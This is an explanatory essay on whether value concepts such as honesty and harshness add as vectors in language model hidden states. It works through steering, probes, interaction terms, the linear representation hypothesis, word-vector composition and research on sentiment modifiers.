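# Do value concepts add up? The limits of vector addition for representing and steering honesty, harm and other values in language models

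## What it means for two concepts to add

Researchers use vector addition to represent and combine concepts in language models. They find a direction in the space of a model's internal numbers that stands for a concept such as honesty, then use it to detect honesty in the text the model is processing or to make the text it writes more honest. To get honesty and kindness together, they add the two directions. The method is popular and needs little compute, but it is less clear that the sum of two directions always stands for the combination of the two concepts. Value concepts such as honesty, cruelty, harm and fairness, which both describe and evaluate, naturally raise this doubt. An honest remark can be tactful or brutal, and it takes some argument to show that the honesty is the same ingredient in both.

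### Hidden states, directions and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers, often more than a thousand. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer computes an update from the vectors of that token and the tokens before it, then adds the update to the token's vector, so the vector comes to carry information about the context. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state (or, in many papers, a residual-stream activation) and is usually written h. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

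Nobody decides in advance what the numbers in h mean. Researchers find a concept's direction by comparison, most often through a difference in means:

v = (average h on examples with the concept) − (average h on examples without it)

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) collected 500 generated texts that display a trait such as joy or evil. For the texts without the trait, they used either 500 that display its opposite or 500 that a model produced from an empty prompt. This choice can give different vectors under the same label, because "honest minus dishonest" and "honest minus empty-prompt text" are different subtractions.

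Another way to get a direction is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from h alone whether the concept is present. A probe usually computes a weighted sum of the numbers in h, written w·h + b, and converts it into a probability. The weights w give a direction. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that a probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label. Even without memorisation, a high score shows only that the concept can be decoded from the hidden state, not that the model uses that information.

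Steering puts a direction to work. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of v to the hidden state at some layer:

h' = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. A negative α steers away from the concept. Constant-strength steering adds the same vector at the same strength for every input. Its best-known form, contrastive activation addition (CAA), computes v from a difference in means.

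### Three claims that people run together

Someone who holds that honesty and harshness "add" inside a model could mean any of the following.

1. *Each concept has a direction.* One vector separates honest hidden states from the rest, or makes the output more honest when a researcher steers with it. The same goes for harshness.
2. *Hidden states add.* The hidden state for a reply that is both honest and harsh equals a neutral baseline plus the honesty direction plus the harshness direction.
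3. *Effects add.* Steering with both vectors changes the model's behaviour by the sum of the changes that each vector causes alone.

The literature on "linear representations" has conflated two ideas: that a feature is one-dimensional, and that features combine by addition and grow in intensity by scaling. Chris Olah conceded in *Circuits Updates* (2024), a bulletin from Anthropic's interpretability researchers, that his team had done this in its influential definition of the term. He thought the additive property was much deeper. Most existing methods could adapt if some concepts turned out to need several dimensions, he argued, but it would be "back to the drawing board" if concepts did not add.

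*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) lists three senses of "linear": simple probes can find the concept, moving along a direction steers the output, and the hidden state is a weighted sum of directions. The paper assumes the third sense, and also that the directions are nearly perpendicular. The other two senses follow from these assumptions. But someone who doubts that honesty and harshness add would want an argument for the claim that hidden states add, which the paper assumes. The list also does not include steering with two concepts at once.

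### Directions without addition

Suppose a model writes feedback on short stories, and a researcher sorts the feedback into four piles: neutral, honest, harsh, and honest and harsh. Averaging the hidden states in each pile gives four vectors. The interaction term is what remains of the combination after subtracting the separate contributions of its parts:

I = h(both) − h(honest) − h(harsh) + h(neutral)

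The neutral average comes back in with a plus sign because each of the two subtracted averages already contains the baseline, and subtracting both removes it once too often. The formula is easier to interpret after a little rearrangement:

I = [h(both) − h(harsh)] − [h(honest) − h(neutral)]

The first bracket is the step that honesty makes among harsh replies, and the second is the step it makes among mild ones. The interaction term is zero exactly when the two steps have the same direction and length.

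With hidden states of only two numbers, one can check this by hand.

| Average hidden state | Parts add | Parts do not add |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Honest | (4, 2) | (4, 2) |
| Harsh | (2, 5) | (2, 5) |
| Honest and harsh | (5, 6) | (3, 7) |
| Interaction term I | (0, 0) | (−2, 1) |

In the middle column, honesty contributes (3, 1) and harshness contributes (1, 4). Adding both to the neutral state gives (5, 6), the position of the combination. In the right-hand column, the combination is at (3, 7) instead. Honesty still contributes (3, 1) among mild replies, but only (1, 2) among harsh ones, a step that is about 30% shorter and 45 degrees from the original direction.

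Both concepts still have perfect probes in the right-hand column. The first number is above 2.5 for every honest state and below 2.5 for all others, and a threshold of 3.5 on the second number separates the harsh states from the rest in the same way. A researcher could train two probes with 100% accuracy and still be wrong about where the combination lies, so the existence of directions does not imply that hidden states add.

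Balanced data moves the error from the combination to the single concept. If the researcher pools all four piles, honesty can be computed as the average of the two honest states minus the average of the other two. The result is (2, 1.5), halfway between the two honesty steps. Harshness, computed the same way, is (0, 4.5). Adding both to the neutral state now gives (3, 7), which is exactly right, but adding honesty alone gives (3, 2.5), when the honest state is at (4, 2). This error is half the interaction term, whatever numbers are in the table.

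A different kind of probe can expose an interaction. When I is zero, the honest and harsh averages sum to the same vector as the neutral and combined averages. Any weighted sum of coordinates then gives the two pairs equal totals, so no linear probe can put "honest or harsh, but not both" on one side of a threshold and the other two averages on the other side. If a linear probe manages it, the parts do not add. (Failure is less informative: the right-hand column defeats such a probe too.)

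Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured how large interaction terms are in real models for words and grammatical classes, such as "walk" as a noun and as a verb. They split each average hidden state into a grand mean, a part for the word, a part for the class, and a remainder for that word in that class. In a two-by-two design, the remainder is I/4, up to sign. Averages over real sentences are noisy, so a raw remainder is almost never zero. To account for this, they computed the remainder separately on two halves of the data and counted only what the halves agreed on.

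Across six pretrained models, the interaction made up less than 1% of the word-and-class structure before the first layer and grew with depth to between 5% and 24%. For nouns and verbs, it ended up larger than the part that all nouns or all verbs share. It was also informative, since a probe could still tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses with 90% to 94% accuracy in the two largest models after the shared noun–verb direction was removed.

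Part of this may come from the architecture. Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial languages, some of them built from purely additive parts. On the additive languages, networks with a standard nonlinear unit developed a tiny but detectable interaction in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Purely linear networks cannot develop one, because applying a linear function to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each part and adding the results.

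Results for nouns and verbs may not carry over to honesty and harshness, and other evidence favors addition. A sparse autoencoder is trained to approximate a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned set, so addition is built in. *PolySAE* (2026) extends the sparse autoencoder with terms for features that occur together and counts how many pairs use them. Of roughly 50 million candidate pairs, 292,361 (about 0.6%) showed a non-negligible interaction, though the exact share depends on the threshold for "non-negligible". Addition therefore looks like a sensible first guess for a randomly chosen pair of features, but value concepts are hardly a random pick, since people so often use them to qualify one another.

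### Addition in the hidden state without addition in behaviour

Even if the interaction term for honesty and harshness is zero, steering with both vectors might not give the sum of their effects.

At the layer where the researcher adds the vectors, their effects on a linear probe's score sum by algebra alone. *RAPTOR* (2026) gives the formula for one vector: if v has length 1 and points along a probe's weights w, adding αv raises the probe's score by α times the length of w, for every input. With two vectors, the shifts in the score add. A linear probe at this layer will therefore show perfect addition whatever the model does with the result afterwards, so it can't test whether effects on behaviour add.

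The layers that follow are nonlinear, so two vectors can have a joint effect even when neither has an effect alone. For example, a unit might output zero until its input passes 1.5, and then output the excess above 1.5. If the honesty and harshness vectors each raise the input from 0 to 1, neither alone changes the output, but together they raise the input to 2 and the unit outputs 0.5. A model contains a great many units of broadly this kind.

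Normalisation can also make one concept weaken another. The attention and feed-forward parts of a layer typically begin by rescaling the hidden state to a standard size. Suppose a hidden state and two steering vectors each have length 1 and are all at right angles. If one vector is added and the total is rescaled to length 1, that vector's component is 0.71. If both are added, each component is only 0.58, so the second concept weakens the first even though their directions don't overlap. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that as the steering strength α grows without limit, the output of a standard transformer comes to depend on the steering vector alone and no longer on the prompt.

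The effects of steering two concepts at once should add fairly well when the steering is gentle, because any smooth function is nearly linear over small enough distances. To a first approximation, the interaction in the output is proportional to the product of the two steering strengths, so halving both strengths halves each separate effect but cuts the interaction to a quarter. However, gentle steering may not change the behaviour enough to be useful, and there is no mathematical guarantee that any strength is both large enough to matter and small enough for the effects to add.

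### Addition on which scale?

Even a purely additive effect can look like an interaction if we measure it on the wrong scale. Probabilities cannot exceed 100%, so they cannot keep rising by equal amounts as log-odds can. The log-odds of a behaviour is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that it occurs to the probability that it does not, so a probability of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0.

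Suppose a behaviour starts at a probability of 50%, or a log-odds of 0, and two steering vectors each add 2 to its log-odds. One vector raises the log-odds to 2 and the probability to 88%. Adding the other raises the log-odds to 4 and the probability to 98%, so the first vector adds 38 percentage points and the second only 10. The interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0 in log-odds but 98 − 88 − 88 + 50 = −28 percentage points in probability, so an observer measuring probability would conclude that the vectors interfere with each other.

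If the same behaviour starts at log-odds −4, or about 2%, one vector raises it to 12% and both raise it to 50%. The interaction in probability is now positive, at +28 points, so the vectors seem to reinforce each other, although only the starting point has changed. Reports that two steering vectors "conflict" or "synergise" are hard to interpret without the baseline and the scale.

Some evidence favors log-odds. Bigelow and colleagues argued that steering should add a constant to the log-odds of a concept whatever the input, and that examples in the prompt should add a further amount that grows with their number. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with yes-or-no questions about five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism, varying the steering strength and giving up to 128 examples. For held-out steering strengths, their predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.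 This is strong support for addition, but it has two limits. The experiment combined one steering vector with a prompt, rather than with a second steering vector. The pattern also held only within a limited range of strengths, beyond which more steering no longer had a predictable effect.

Log-odds are also simplest when there are only two possible answers. In open text there are thousands of possible tokens. Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed, first in a simplified model and then in experiments on eleven language models, that a given token's probability often rises with steering strength, peaks, and then falls as a few other tokens come to dominate. Doubling the strength means adding a vector to itself, and even in this simplest case of addition, the second copy can undo the first copy's effect on a particular token's probability.

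People who deploy a steered model may care more about probabilities, such as how often the model lies. They can't work that out just from knowing that effects add in log-odds.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Much of the research on directions appeals to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 612 papers that used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from 2025. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses have linear directions, from a weak version, in which some do.

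A single counterexample can refute the strong version, and researchers have found several, including the days of the week, which lie on a circle. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, judged the strong version almost certainly false if it also requires the directions to hold across contexts, scale smoothly and stay independent of one another. Smith originally criticized a broader view, in which each direction also has a single meaning that people can understand, and later thought the title should have called that view wrong outright.

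The weak version has the opposite problem, which is that it is hard to disprove. If honesty turns out to have no direction in some model, a defender can reply that the claim covers only some concepts and honesty is not one of them. Finding a direction for sentiment is also no evidence of one for fairness, and a result for one model may not hold for its successor. Lee and colleagues conclude that the question can't be answered until one specifies the model, layer, feature and data, and whether the claim is that a concept can be decoded or that the model uses it.

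How a feature is defined can determine whether a linear probe finds it. In a model that had learned the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62% to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. A researcher who tested only for black and white could have concluded that the model does not represent the board linearly. The same could happen with "harmful", which might mean harmful to the user, harmful to someone else, or merely a topic that gets requests refused.

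Establishing the strong hypothesis for every value concept in a model would show that each concept has a direction, but not that the concepts add, as the right-hand column of the table shows. Conversely, on Anthropic's account, a concept that needs two or more dimensions can still add to others if it stays roughly at right angles to them. A counterexample to the strong hypothesis therefore doesn't settle whether two particular concepts add, and finding out requires measuring the combination.

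## Adding word vectors: why it works and where it breaks

Researchers added word vectors long before anyone steered a language model. From the 1990s, they gave each word one fixed vector and summed or averaged these vectors to represent a phrase, a sentence or a student's essay. Word vectors are simpler than hidden states because "honest" has the same vector in every sentence. This makes it easier to see what addition does and why it sometimes fails.

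### Vectors from contexts

The method relies on the observation that words with similar meanings tend to occur near the same other words. The simplest way to build a vector is to count those neighbours. Grefenstette (2013), in *Category-Theoretic Quantitative Compositional Distributional Models of Natural Language Semantics*, gives an example with three context words: "furry", "pet" and "stroke". If "dog" appears in the same sentence as them 2, 2 and 1 times, its vector is (2, 2, 1). The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If "cat" has the vector (3, 1, 0) and "snake" has (0, 2, 2), the cosine is 0.84 for dog and cat and 0.71 for dog and snake.

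Practical versions use thousands of context words. They also replace each raw count with a ratio, which measures how much more often the context word appears near the target word than in text generally.

Most phrases are too rare for their vectors to be built by counting neighbours, as word vectors are. *The Mechanism of Additive Composition* (Tian, Okazaki and Inui, 2015) reports that about 16,000 words occur more than 200 times in the British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million words of text, but only 46,000 two-word phrases do, out of 256 million possible pairs. The vectors for nearly all phrases therefore have to be computed from the vectors of their words.

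### Adding and multiplying

Mitchell and Lapata (2008), in *Vector-based Models of Semantic Composition*, compared several ways of doing this. Write u and v for the two word vectors, p for the phrase vector, and a subscript i for the i-th number in each. The two basic models are:

additive: pᵢ = uᵢ + vᵢ

multiplicative: pᵢ = uᵢ × vᵢ

Their illustration uses invented counts for "horse" and "run":

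| | animal | stable | village | gallop | jockey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse | 0 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| run | 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 14 | 6 | 14 | 4 |
| Product | 0 | 48 | 8 | 40 | 0 |

The sum keeps whatever either word contributes. The product is large only where both words have large values, so it gives more weight to "stable" and "gallop" than to "village". It also removes "jockey", which most people would want to keep for a running horse. Kartsaklis (2014), in *Compositional Operators in Distributional Semantics*, compares the sum to a union of features and the product to an intersection.

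Mitchell and Lapata tested the models on how a verb's sense depends on its noun. For example, "glowed" means something close to "burned" in "The fire glowed", but close to "beamed" in "The face glowed". Each of their 120 items paired a sentence like these with a version that replaced the verb with either the fitting or the unfitting alternative. Forty-nine volunteers rated the similarity of the paired sentences from 1 to 7.

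Addition failed to distinguish fitting verbs from unfitting ones. The average cosine was 0.59 for both, whereas multiplication gave 0.42 for fitting verbs and 0.28 for unfitting ones. The rank correlation with the volunteers' ratings (1 when two orderings agree perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated) was 0.04 for addition and 0.17 for multiplication. For comparison, one volunteer's ratings correlated with the others' at 0.40 on average. Leaving out the noun gave a correlation of 0.08, so adding it did not help.

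Subtracting the sum for "fire burned" from the sum for "fire glowed" cancels "fire" and leaves glowed − burned. Replacing "fire" with "face" gives the same difference. Under addition, the noun cannot change the distance between the two sentences, though it can change their cosine, which also depends on the lengths of the vectors. The test therefore measured the interaction between noun and verb, which an additive model sets to zero by construction.

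Addition did better when the task depended less on interactions. In *Composition in Distributional Models of Semantics*, Mitchell and Lapata (2010) used similarity ratings from 204 people for pairs of phrases that ranged from near-synonyms ("vast amount" and "large quantity") to unrelated ones ("practical difficulty" and "cold air"). They tried a second kind of word vector, in which each number reflects how strongly the word belongs to one of 100 topics that a statistical model found in the text. The table gives rank correlations with the human ratings.

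| Method | Adjective–noun | Noun–noun | Verb–object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, neighbour vectors | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Multiplication, neighbour vectors | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Addition, topic vectors | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Multiplication, topic vectors | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Agreement between people | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

Multiplication works better with neighbour vectors, while addition works as well or better with topic vectors. Mitchell and Lapata's explanation is that most words belong to only a few topics, so topic vectors contain many zeros, and multiplying two of them discards most of what they contain. With neighbour vectors, adding the adjective and noun scored 0.36 on adjective–noun phrases, worse than the 0.43 from using the noun alone.

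Whether a combination of word vectors counts as additive depends on the scale. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so Mitchell and Lapata could have computed their multiplicative model by taking the logarithm of every nonzero component, adding, and converting back. The neighbour vectors therefore don't show that word meanings multiply rather than add. The same dependence on scale applies to the probabilities and log-odds of a steered behaviour.

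### Why a sum can behave like AND

Some word vectors are on a logarithmic scale from the start. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, worked with the skip-gram model, a small network that learns vectors by predicting which words occur near a given word. Each word w has a vector v(w) for its role as the given word, and each context word c has a second vector v′(c) for its role as the word to predict. The model's probability for c is

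p(c | w) = exp(v′(c)·v(w)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the total of the exponentials over the whole vocabulary, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. Training adjusts both sets of vectors to give high probability to the neighbours that actually occur.

Taking logarithms turns this into log p(c | w) = v′(c)·v(w) − log Z(w). For two words a and b, it follows that

v′(c)·(v(a) + v(b)) = log p(c | a) + log p(c | b) + log Z(a) + log Z(b)

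The two Z terms are the same for every context word, so they only affect the overall scale. If the sum v(a) + v(b) replaces a single word's vector in the model, the probability of a context word c is therefore proportional to the product p(c | a) × p(c | b). A context word gets a high probability only if both a and b make it reasonably likely, which is why Mikolov and colleagues compare vector addition to a logical AND.

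This example uses invented probabilities and only three context words. The last column is the product of the two probabilities, rescaled to total 100%.

| Context word | Near "Russian" | Near "river" | Average of the two | Product, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volga | 30% | 30% | 30% | 58% |
| Moscow | 65% | 5% | 35% | 21% |
| Thames | 5% | 65% | 35% | 21% |

"Volga" comes last if we average the probabilities and first by a wide margin if we multiply them. A context that suits one word very well can have a high average even if it suits the other badly, but the bad fit makes the product much smaller.

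Mikolov and colleagues added some pairs of word vectors and looked up the words and phrases whose vectors were closest to each sum. "Czech" plus "currency" gave "koruna", and "Vietnam" plus "capital" gave "Hanoi". For "Russian" plus "river", the closest was "Moscow", with "Volga River" second. These few examples aren't a systematic test, but they fit the derivation, and the last one shows that a strong association with one word can still outweigh a moderate association with both.

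The derivation tells us what the sum represents, but not whether that is the right distribution for the phrase. By Bayes' rule, if the appearances of a and b are independent of each other once we know that c is nearby, the correct probability of c given both words is proportional to

p(c | a) × p(c | b) / p(c)

The plain product omits the division by p(c), so it counts the overall frequency of common words twice. Mikolov and colleagues reduced the imbalance by randomly discarding many occurrences of frequent words before training, though their aims were speed and better vectors for rare words. They also trained with faster approximations to the formula, because computing Z over a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands of words takes too long. Adding skip-gram vectors therefore tends to act as an AND, but not exactly.

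The independence condition is harder to repair. "Air Canada" is an airline, and its typical contexts do not follow from those of "air" and "Canada". Mikolov and colleagues gave each such phrase its own vector, as if it were a single word. This works for fixed names, but it does not build the phrase's meaning from its words, and it would require a new vector for every phrase whose meaning can't be derived that way.

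### How large the error can be

Tian and colleagues proved a limit on the error of addition for two-word phrases. They imagine an infinitely large body of text, in which every plausible phrase occurs often enough to have a reliable vector of its own. The error is the distance between this vector and the average of the two word vectors. If a is the share of the first word's occurrences that are not next to the second word, and b is the share of the second word's occurrences that are not next to the first, then

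error ≤ √(½(a² + b² + ab))

on a scale where a typical vector has length 1. The more exclusively two words occur together, the smaller the error can be.

The proof starts from the fact that "tax" and "rate" each occur whenever "tax rate" does, with nearly the same neighbours. The vector for "tax" is therefore roughly (1 − a) times the phrase vector plus a times a vector for all the other uses of "tax". The same goes for "rate", with b in place of a. Substituting both into the error leaves half the length of

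(a + b) × phrase − a × other uses of "tax" − b × other uses of "rate"

The other uses of the two words come from separate stretches of text, so Tian and colleagues assume the vectors for these uses are unrelated and therefore perpendicular. They also assume the phrase somewhat resembles the other uses of each word, which can only make the total shorter. The squared length is then at most (a + b)² + a² + b², and halving the square root gives the bound. Intuitively, averaging preserves the contexts the two words share and partly cancels the rest.

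The result also depends on how the vectors are built. The function that converts context probabilities into vector components must rise steeply near zero and flatten out for larger values, so a logarithm works but raw probabilities do not.

Under this bound, the error is at most 0.61 if half of each word's occurrences are in the phrase. If the words almost always occur apart, the limit rises to about 1.22, which is also the error we would get if the phrase vector and the two word vectors were all perpendicular, meaning the phrase had nothing in common with its words. The theorem therefore guarantees very little when the words rarely occur together.

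Most phrases are close to that case. For example, "honesty" rarely comes right after "brutal". Tian and colleagues regard the theorem as support for adding words even in rare phrases, since it covers phrases that no real collection of text contains. But a rare phrase made of common words has a and b close to 1, where the guarantee is weak. They also found the bound very tight in experiments, so one can't assume the true error is usually much smaller. The guarantee is strongest for names such as "Burkina Faso", whose parts rarely occur alone and whose meaning nobody works out from the parts. An average can therefore predict a phrase's contexts very well even when the phrase's meaning doesn't come from combining the meanings of its words.

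### Order, length and sense

Adding word vectors gives the same result in any order, so "A harmed B" and "B harmed A" have the same vector. Any moral assessment of the event depends on who harmed whom, and the sum alone doesn't contain that information. Componentwise multiplication has the same problem.

Giving the first noun a larger weight than the second would make the sum depend on word order, but Grefenstette objects that "The dog bit the man" and "The man was bitten by the dog" would then get different vectors, although they describe the same event. Giving each part of speech its own weight doesn't help either, because "dog" and "man" are both nouns. Tian and colleagues had more success by labeling context words to distinguish the left-hand word of a pair from the right-hand one, so that averaging can give an ordered pair and its reverse different vectors. Their method captures the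 order of two adjacent words, but not who did what in a sentence.

Sums also become vague as more words are added. If n word vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, their sum has length √n, so its cosine with each word is 1/√n. That is 0.71 for two words, 0.32 for ten and 0.22 for twenty. More context usually makes a word's meaning more precise to people, but here each added word moves the sum further from all the others. Multiplying the vectors component by component has the opposite problem, because it removes too much. If a random half of each vector's components are zero, the product of ten vectors has only about one nonzero component in a thousand.

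Words with several senses cause trouble even in short phrases. "Run" means something different in "the horse ran" and "the color ran", but its one vector mixes the contexts of both. Adding "horse" strengthens the animal contexts but doesn't weaken the ones about dyes. In 2001, the cognitive psychologist Walter Kintsch proposed fixing this by also adding the vectors of words similar to "run" that are close to "horse", such as "gallop". When Mitchell and Lapata tested this method on their 120 items, the correlation with human ratings was 0.09, hardly better than ignoring the noun. In their later study, it did worse than plain addition in nearly every comparison.

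In 2008, Katrin Erk and Sebastian Padó proposed another approach, which gives each word several vectors. As Kartsaklis (2014) describes it in *Compositional Distributional Semantics with Compact Closed Categories and Frobenius Algebras*, one vector represents the word itself, others the arguments it tends to take, and others the words that tend to take it as an argument. A verb can then carry information about its likely subjects, and a noun about what the thing it names is likely to do. Kartsaklis also found that choosing a word's sense before combining it with others improved every class of composition model he tested, including the simple ones, so some of the failures blamed on addition come from the word vectors being added.

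That remedy works better for words like "bank", which have a few unrelated meanings, than for words of praise and blame. "Good" has no clean list of senses. Mitchell and Lapata note that a good neighbour who is a lawyer isn't necessarily a good lawyer, and that some of what makes a good lawyer, such as nit-picking or refusing to give an inch, would make a bad neighbour. The noun sets the standard for what counts as good, so a single vector for "good" that contributes the same thing to both phrases can't be right for both.

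### Words that act on other words

Some modifiers remove properties. A fake pistol looks like a pistol but does not fire. Imagine vectors of two numbers, the first for looking like a weapon and the second for firepower, with "pistol" at (5, 4) and "cannon" at (5, 9). To get "fake pistol" to (5, 0) by addition, the vector for "fake" must be (0, −4). But the same vector puts "fake cannon" at (5, 5), which is more firepower than a real pistol has. No fixed vector works for both nouns, because the right amount to subtract depends on how much was there. (Negation presents addition with a related problem.)

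The main repair is to stop treating the adjective as a vector of the same kind as the noun. The adjective becomes a matrix, a square table of numbers that converts one vector into another:

p = A n, where pᵢ = Aᵢ₁n₁ + Aᵢ₂n₂ + …

For "fake", the matrix could have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). It keeps the first number and sets the second to zero, so the pistol and the cannon both become (5, 0). More generally, the change a matrix makes to a noun's vector depends on the noun, whereas adding a vector makes the same change to every noun. Constant-strength steering treats a value concept the way the additive model treats an adjective, by adding the same vector whatever the input.

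In the scheme that Kartsaklis surveys, a transitive verb needs a bigger table, a cube of numbers called a tensor with three indices. Multiplying it by a subject vector on one side and an object vector on another gives a vector for the sentence. Because the two sides have different entries, "A harmed B" and "B harmed A" can get different vectors. Bob Coecke, Mehrnoosh Sadrzadeh and Stephen Clark generalized the idea in 2010 using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures shared by different systems. In their framework, the grammar of a sentence determines which tensors apply to which vectors and in what order. Grefenstette built working models from it and found that they outperformed other composition methods in tests on sentences with ambiguous verbs.

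The main problem is size. With vectors of 300 numbers, an adjective needs 90,000 numbers and a transitive verb needs 27 million, or about 216 megabytes at eight bytes per number. All of them have to be estimated from examples of that particular word, and examples are scarce for all but common words. The method still needs far less storage than an older scheme that multiplied every component of every word with every component of the others. By Kartsaklis's calculation, that scheme needs more than 19 terabytes for "dog bites man" with grammatical roles attached. Function words are also a problem. It was unclear what tensor should represent a preposition, a relative pronoun or a connective such as "and", and Kartsaklis judged in his survey that this restricted the method to simple constructions. His thesis proposed tensors for several of these words.

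### Simple addition as a competitor

Despite these defects, addition worked surprisingly well in practice. In *A Comparison of Vector-based Representations for Semantic Composition*, Blacoe and Lapata (2012) compared word vectors from three sources: plain neighbour counts, counts that record grammatical relations, and a neural language model. They combined each kind of vector by addition, by multiplication, and, separately, with a neural network that merges words step by step along the sentence's grammatical tree. They tested the combinations on the phrase ratings from 2010 and on paraphrase detection, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing.

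The simple methods did as well as the more computationally intensive ones on both tasks. Blacoe and Lapata concluded that how well the kind of vector suits the method of combining matters more than the amount of training text or the size of the vectors. This agrees with the earlier reversal between neighbour and topic vectors. Two years later, Kartsaklis described addition and multiplication as baselines that are hard for more sophisticated models to beat.

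This is evidence for addition, because a method with no parameters to learn could easily have lost badly. The result may also reflect the tasks, since two sentences that mean the same thing usually share many related words, and a sum detects that well. Addition can measure a text's topic well and still represent its claims poorly, because it ignores who did what to whom. This lowers its score only on pairs that use the same words to describe different events, so the size of the loss depends on how many such pairs the test contains.

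### Adding a difference

The best-known results on word vectors involve subtraction as well. Mikolov and colleagues report that the vector for "Madrid", minus "Spain", plus "France", is closer to "Paris" than to any other word. If the match were exact, we would have

Paris − France − Madrid + Spain = 0

This has the same form as the interaction term I, with country and "capital of" in place of harshness and honesty. An analogy test therefore checks, for each relation, whether adding the same vector to one member of each pair gives the other.

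The check is loose, however, because the answer only has to be the nearest word in the vocabulary, at whatever distance, and the procedure excludes the three words in the question. Without that exclusion, "France" might sometimes be the nearest word because the step from country to capital is short. Mikolov and colleagues got 61% of the answers right with their best 300-number vectors, on a test that included analogies such as "quick" to "quickly" alongside countries and capitals. On a separate test with phrases, such as a city and its ice hockey team, they reached 72% after training on 33 billion words, compared with 66% on 6 billion.

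They noted that vectors from recurrent networks, which are highly nonlinear, also improve markedly on analogies with more training data. Nonlinear models therefore also seem to develop some linear structure without anyone imposing it, so the skip-gram model's linear formula may not fully explain these regularities.

Later results were less favorable. GloVe, a popular set of word vectors from Stanford, scores about 75% on the older analogy test but below 30% on the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which gives equal weight to 40 kinds of relation. A small error can make the wrong word nearest, so a low score doesn't prove that the interaction term is large. But the gap between the tests suggests that the high scores depended a good deal on which relations were tested. Success with capital cities is therefore weak evidence that the step from "honest" to "dishonest" matches the step from "fair"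 to "unfair".

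## When evaluative words and moral considerations are combined

A model that adds the vectors for honesty and cruelty makes a mistake only if the values themselves do not add. If hidden states add, so do the scores of a linear probe that uses them to measure how good a remark is. So if honesty improves a kind remark more than a cruel one, an accurate model needs either an interaction term in the hidden state or a nonlinear way of computing value from it.

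### Words that strengthen, weaken and clash

In *The Relation of Adverb-Adjective Word Combinations to Their Components*, Cliff (1955) looked for a "law of word mixture" for phrases such as "very good". Cliff (1959) then argued in *Adverbs as Multipliers* that an adverb of degree multiplies the adjective's position on a scale from unfavorable to favorable. If "good" is at 2, "bad" is at −2 and "very" multiplies by 1.25, then "very good" is at 2.5 and "very bad" is at −2.5. If "very" instead added 0.5, "very good" would still be at 2.5, but "very bad" would be at −1.5, which is milder than "bad". Taking logarithms would make the multiplication rule additive, but only if we treat favorable and unfavorable words separately, because negative numbers have no real logarithm.

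Cliff planned to redefine the class of adverbs to include only those that follow the law, so an adverb that doesn't follow it narrows the law's scope but doesn't refute the law.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, measured a wider range of modifiers, using 1,621 common positive and negative words and 1,586 phrases built from them. People saw four of these terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. A term's score is the share of times it was picked as most positive minus the share of times it was picked as most negative, so scores range from −1 to 1. Differences below about 0.07 were too small for people to notice reliably.

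Modal verbs such as "could", "might" and "should" lowered the scores of positive words by 0.32 on average and raised those of negative words by 0.24. Multiplying the scores by a number below 1 has this effect, whereas adding a constant would move both in the same direction. The effect also varied between modals, with "would have been" lowering positive words' scores by 0.49 and "can" by only 0.21.

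Degree adverbs had smaller and less regular effects. "Certainly" raised the score of "important" by 0.21 but lowered that of "hope" by 0.31. No single added constant fits both changes, and because both words are positive, no single multiplier does either. Of 435 phrases that put a degree adverb before a positive word, 212 scored noticeably lower than the word alone and 106 noticeably higher. The scale may explain part of this, since a word already scoring near 1 has little room to rise.

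Phrases that contain both positive and negative words raise a further problem. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Sentiment Composition of Words with Opposing Polarities*, collected ratings for 576 such phrases from Twitter, including "happy tears" and "great loss". When a positive adjective came before a negative noun, 53% of the phrases were negative, so knowing the signs of the two words barely helps predict the sign of the phrase. "Great" usually expresses praise, but in "great loss" it makes the loss worse.

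They then tried to predict whether a two-word phrase was positive. Always guessing the more common answer was right 57% of the time, and going by the more strongly charged word was right 67% of the time. A nonlinear classifier given each word's score and part of speech was right 75% of the time, and 82% when it was also given the words themselves. The value of a phrase therefore depends on more than the values of its words. This doesn't prove that the words interact, because "great" could add the same amount to every phrase, but an amount different from its score on its own. They had also deliberately chosen hard phrases.

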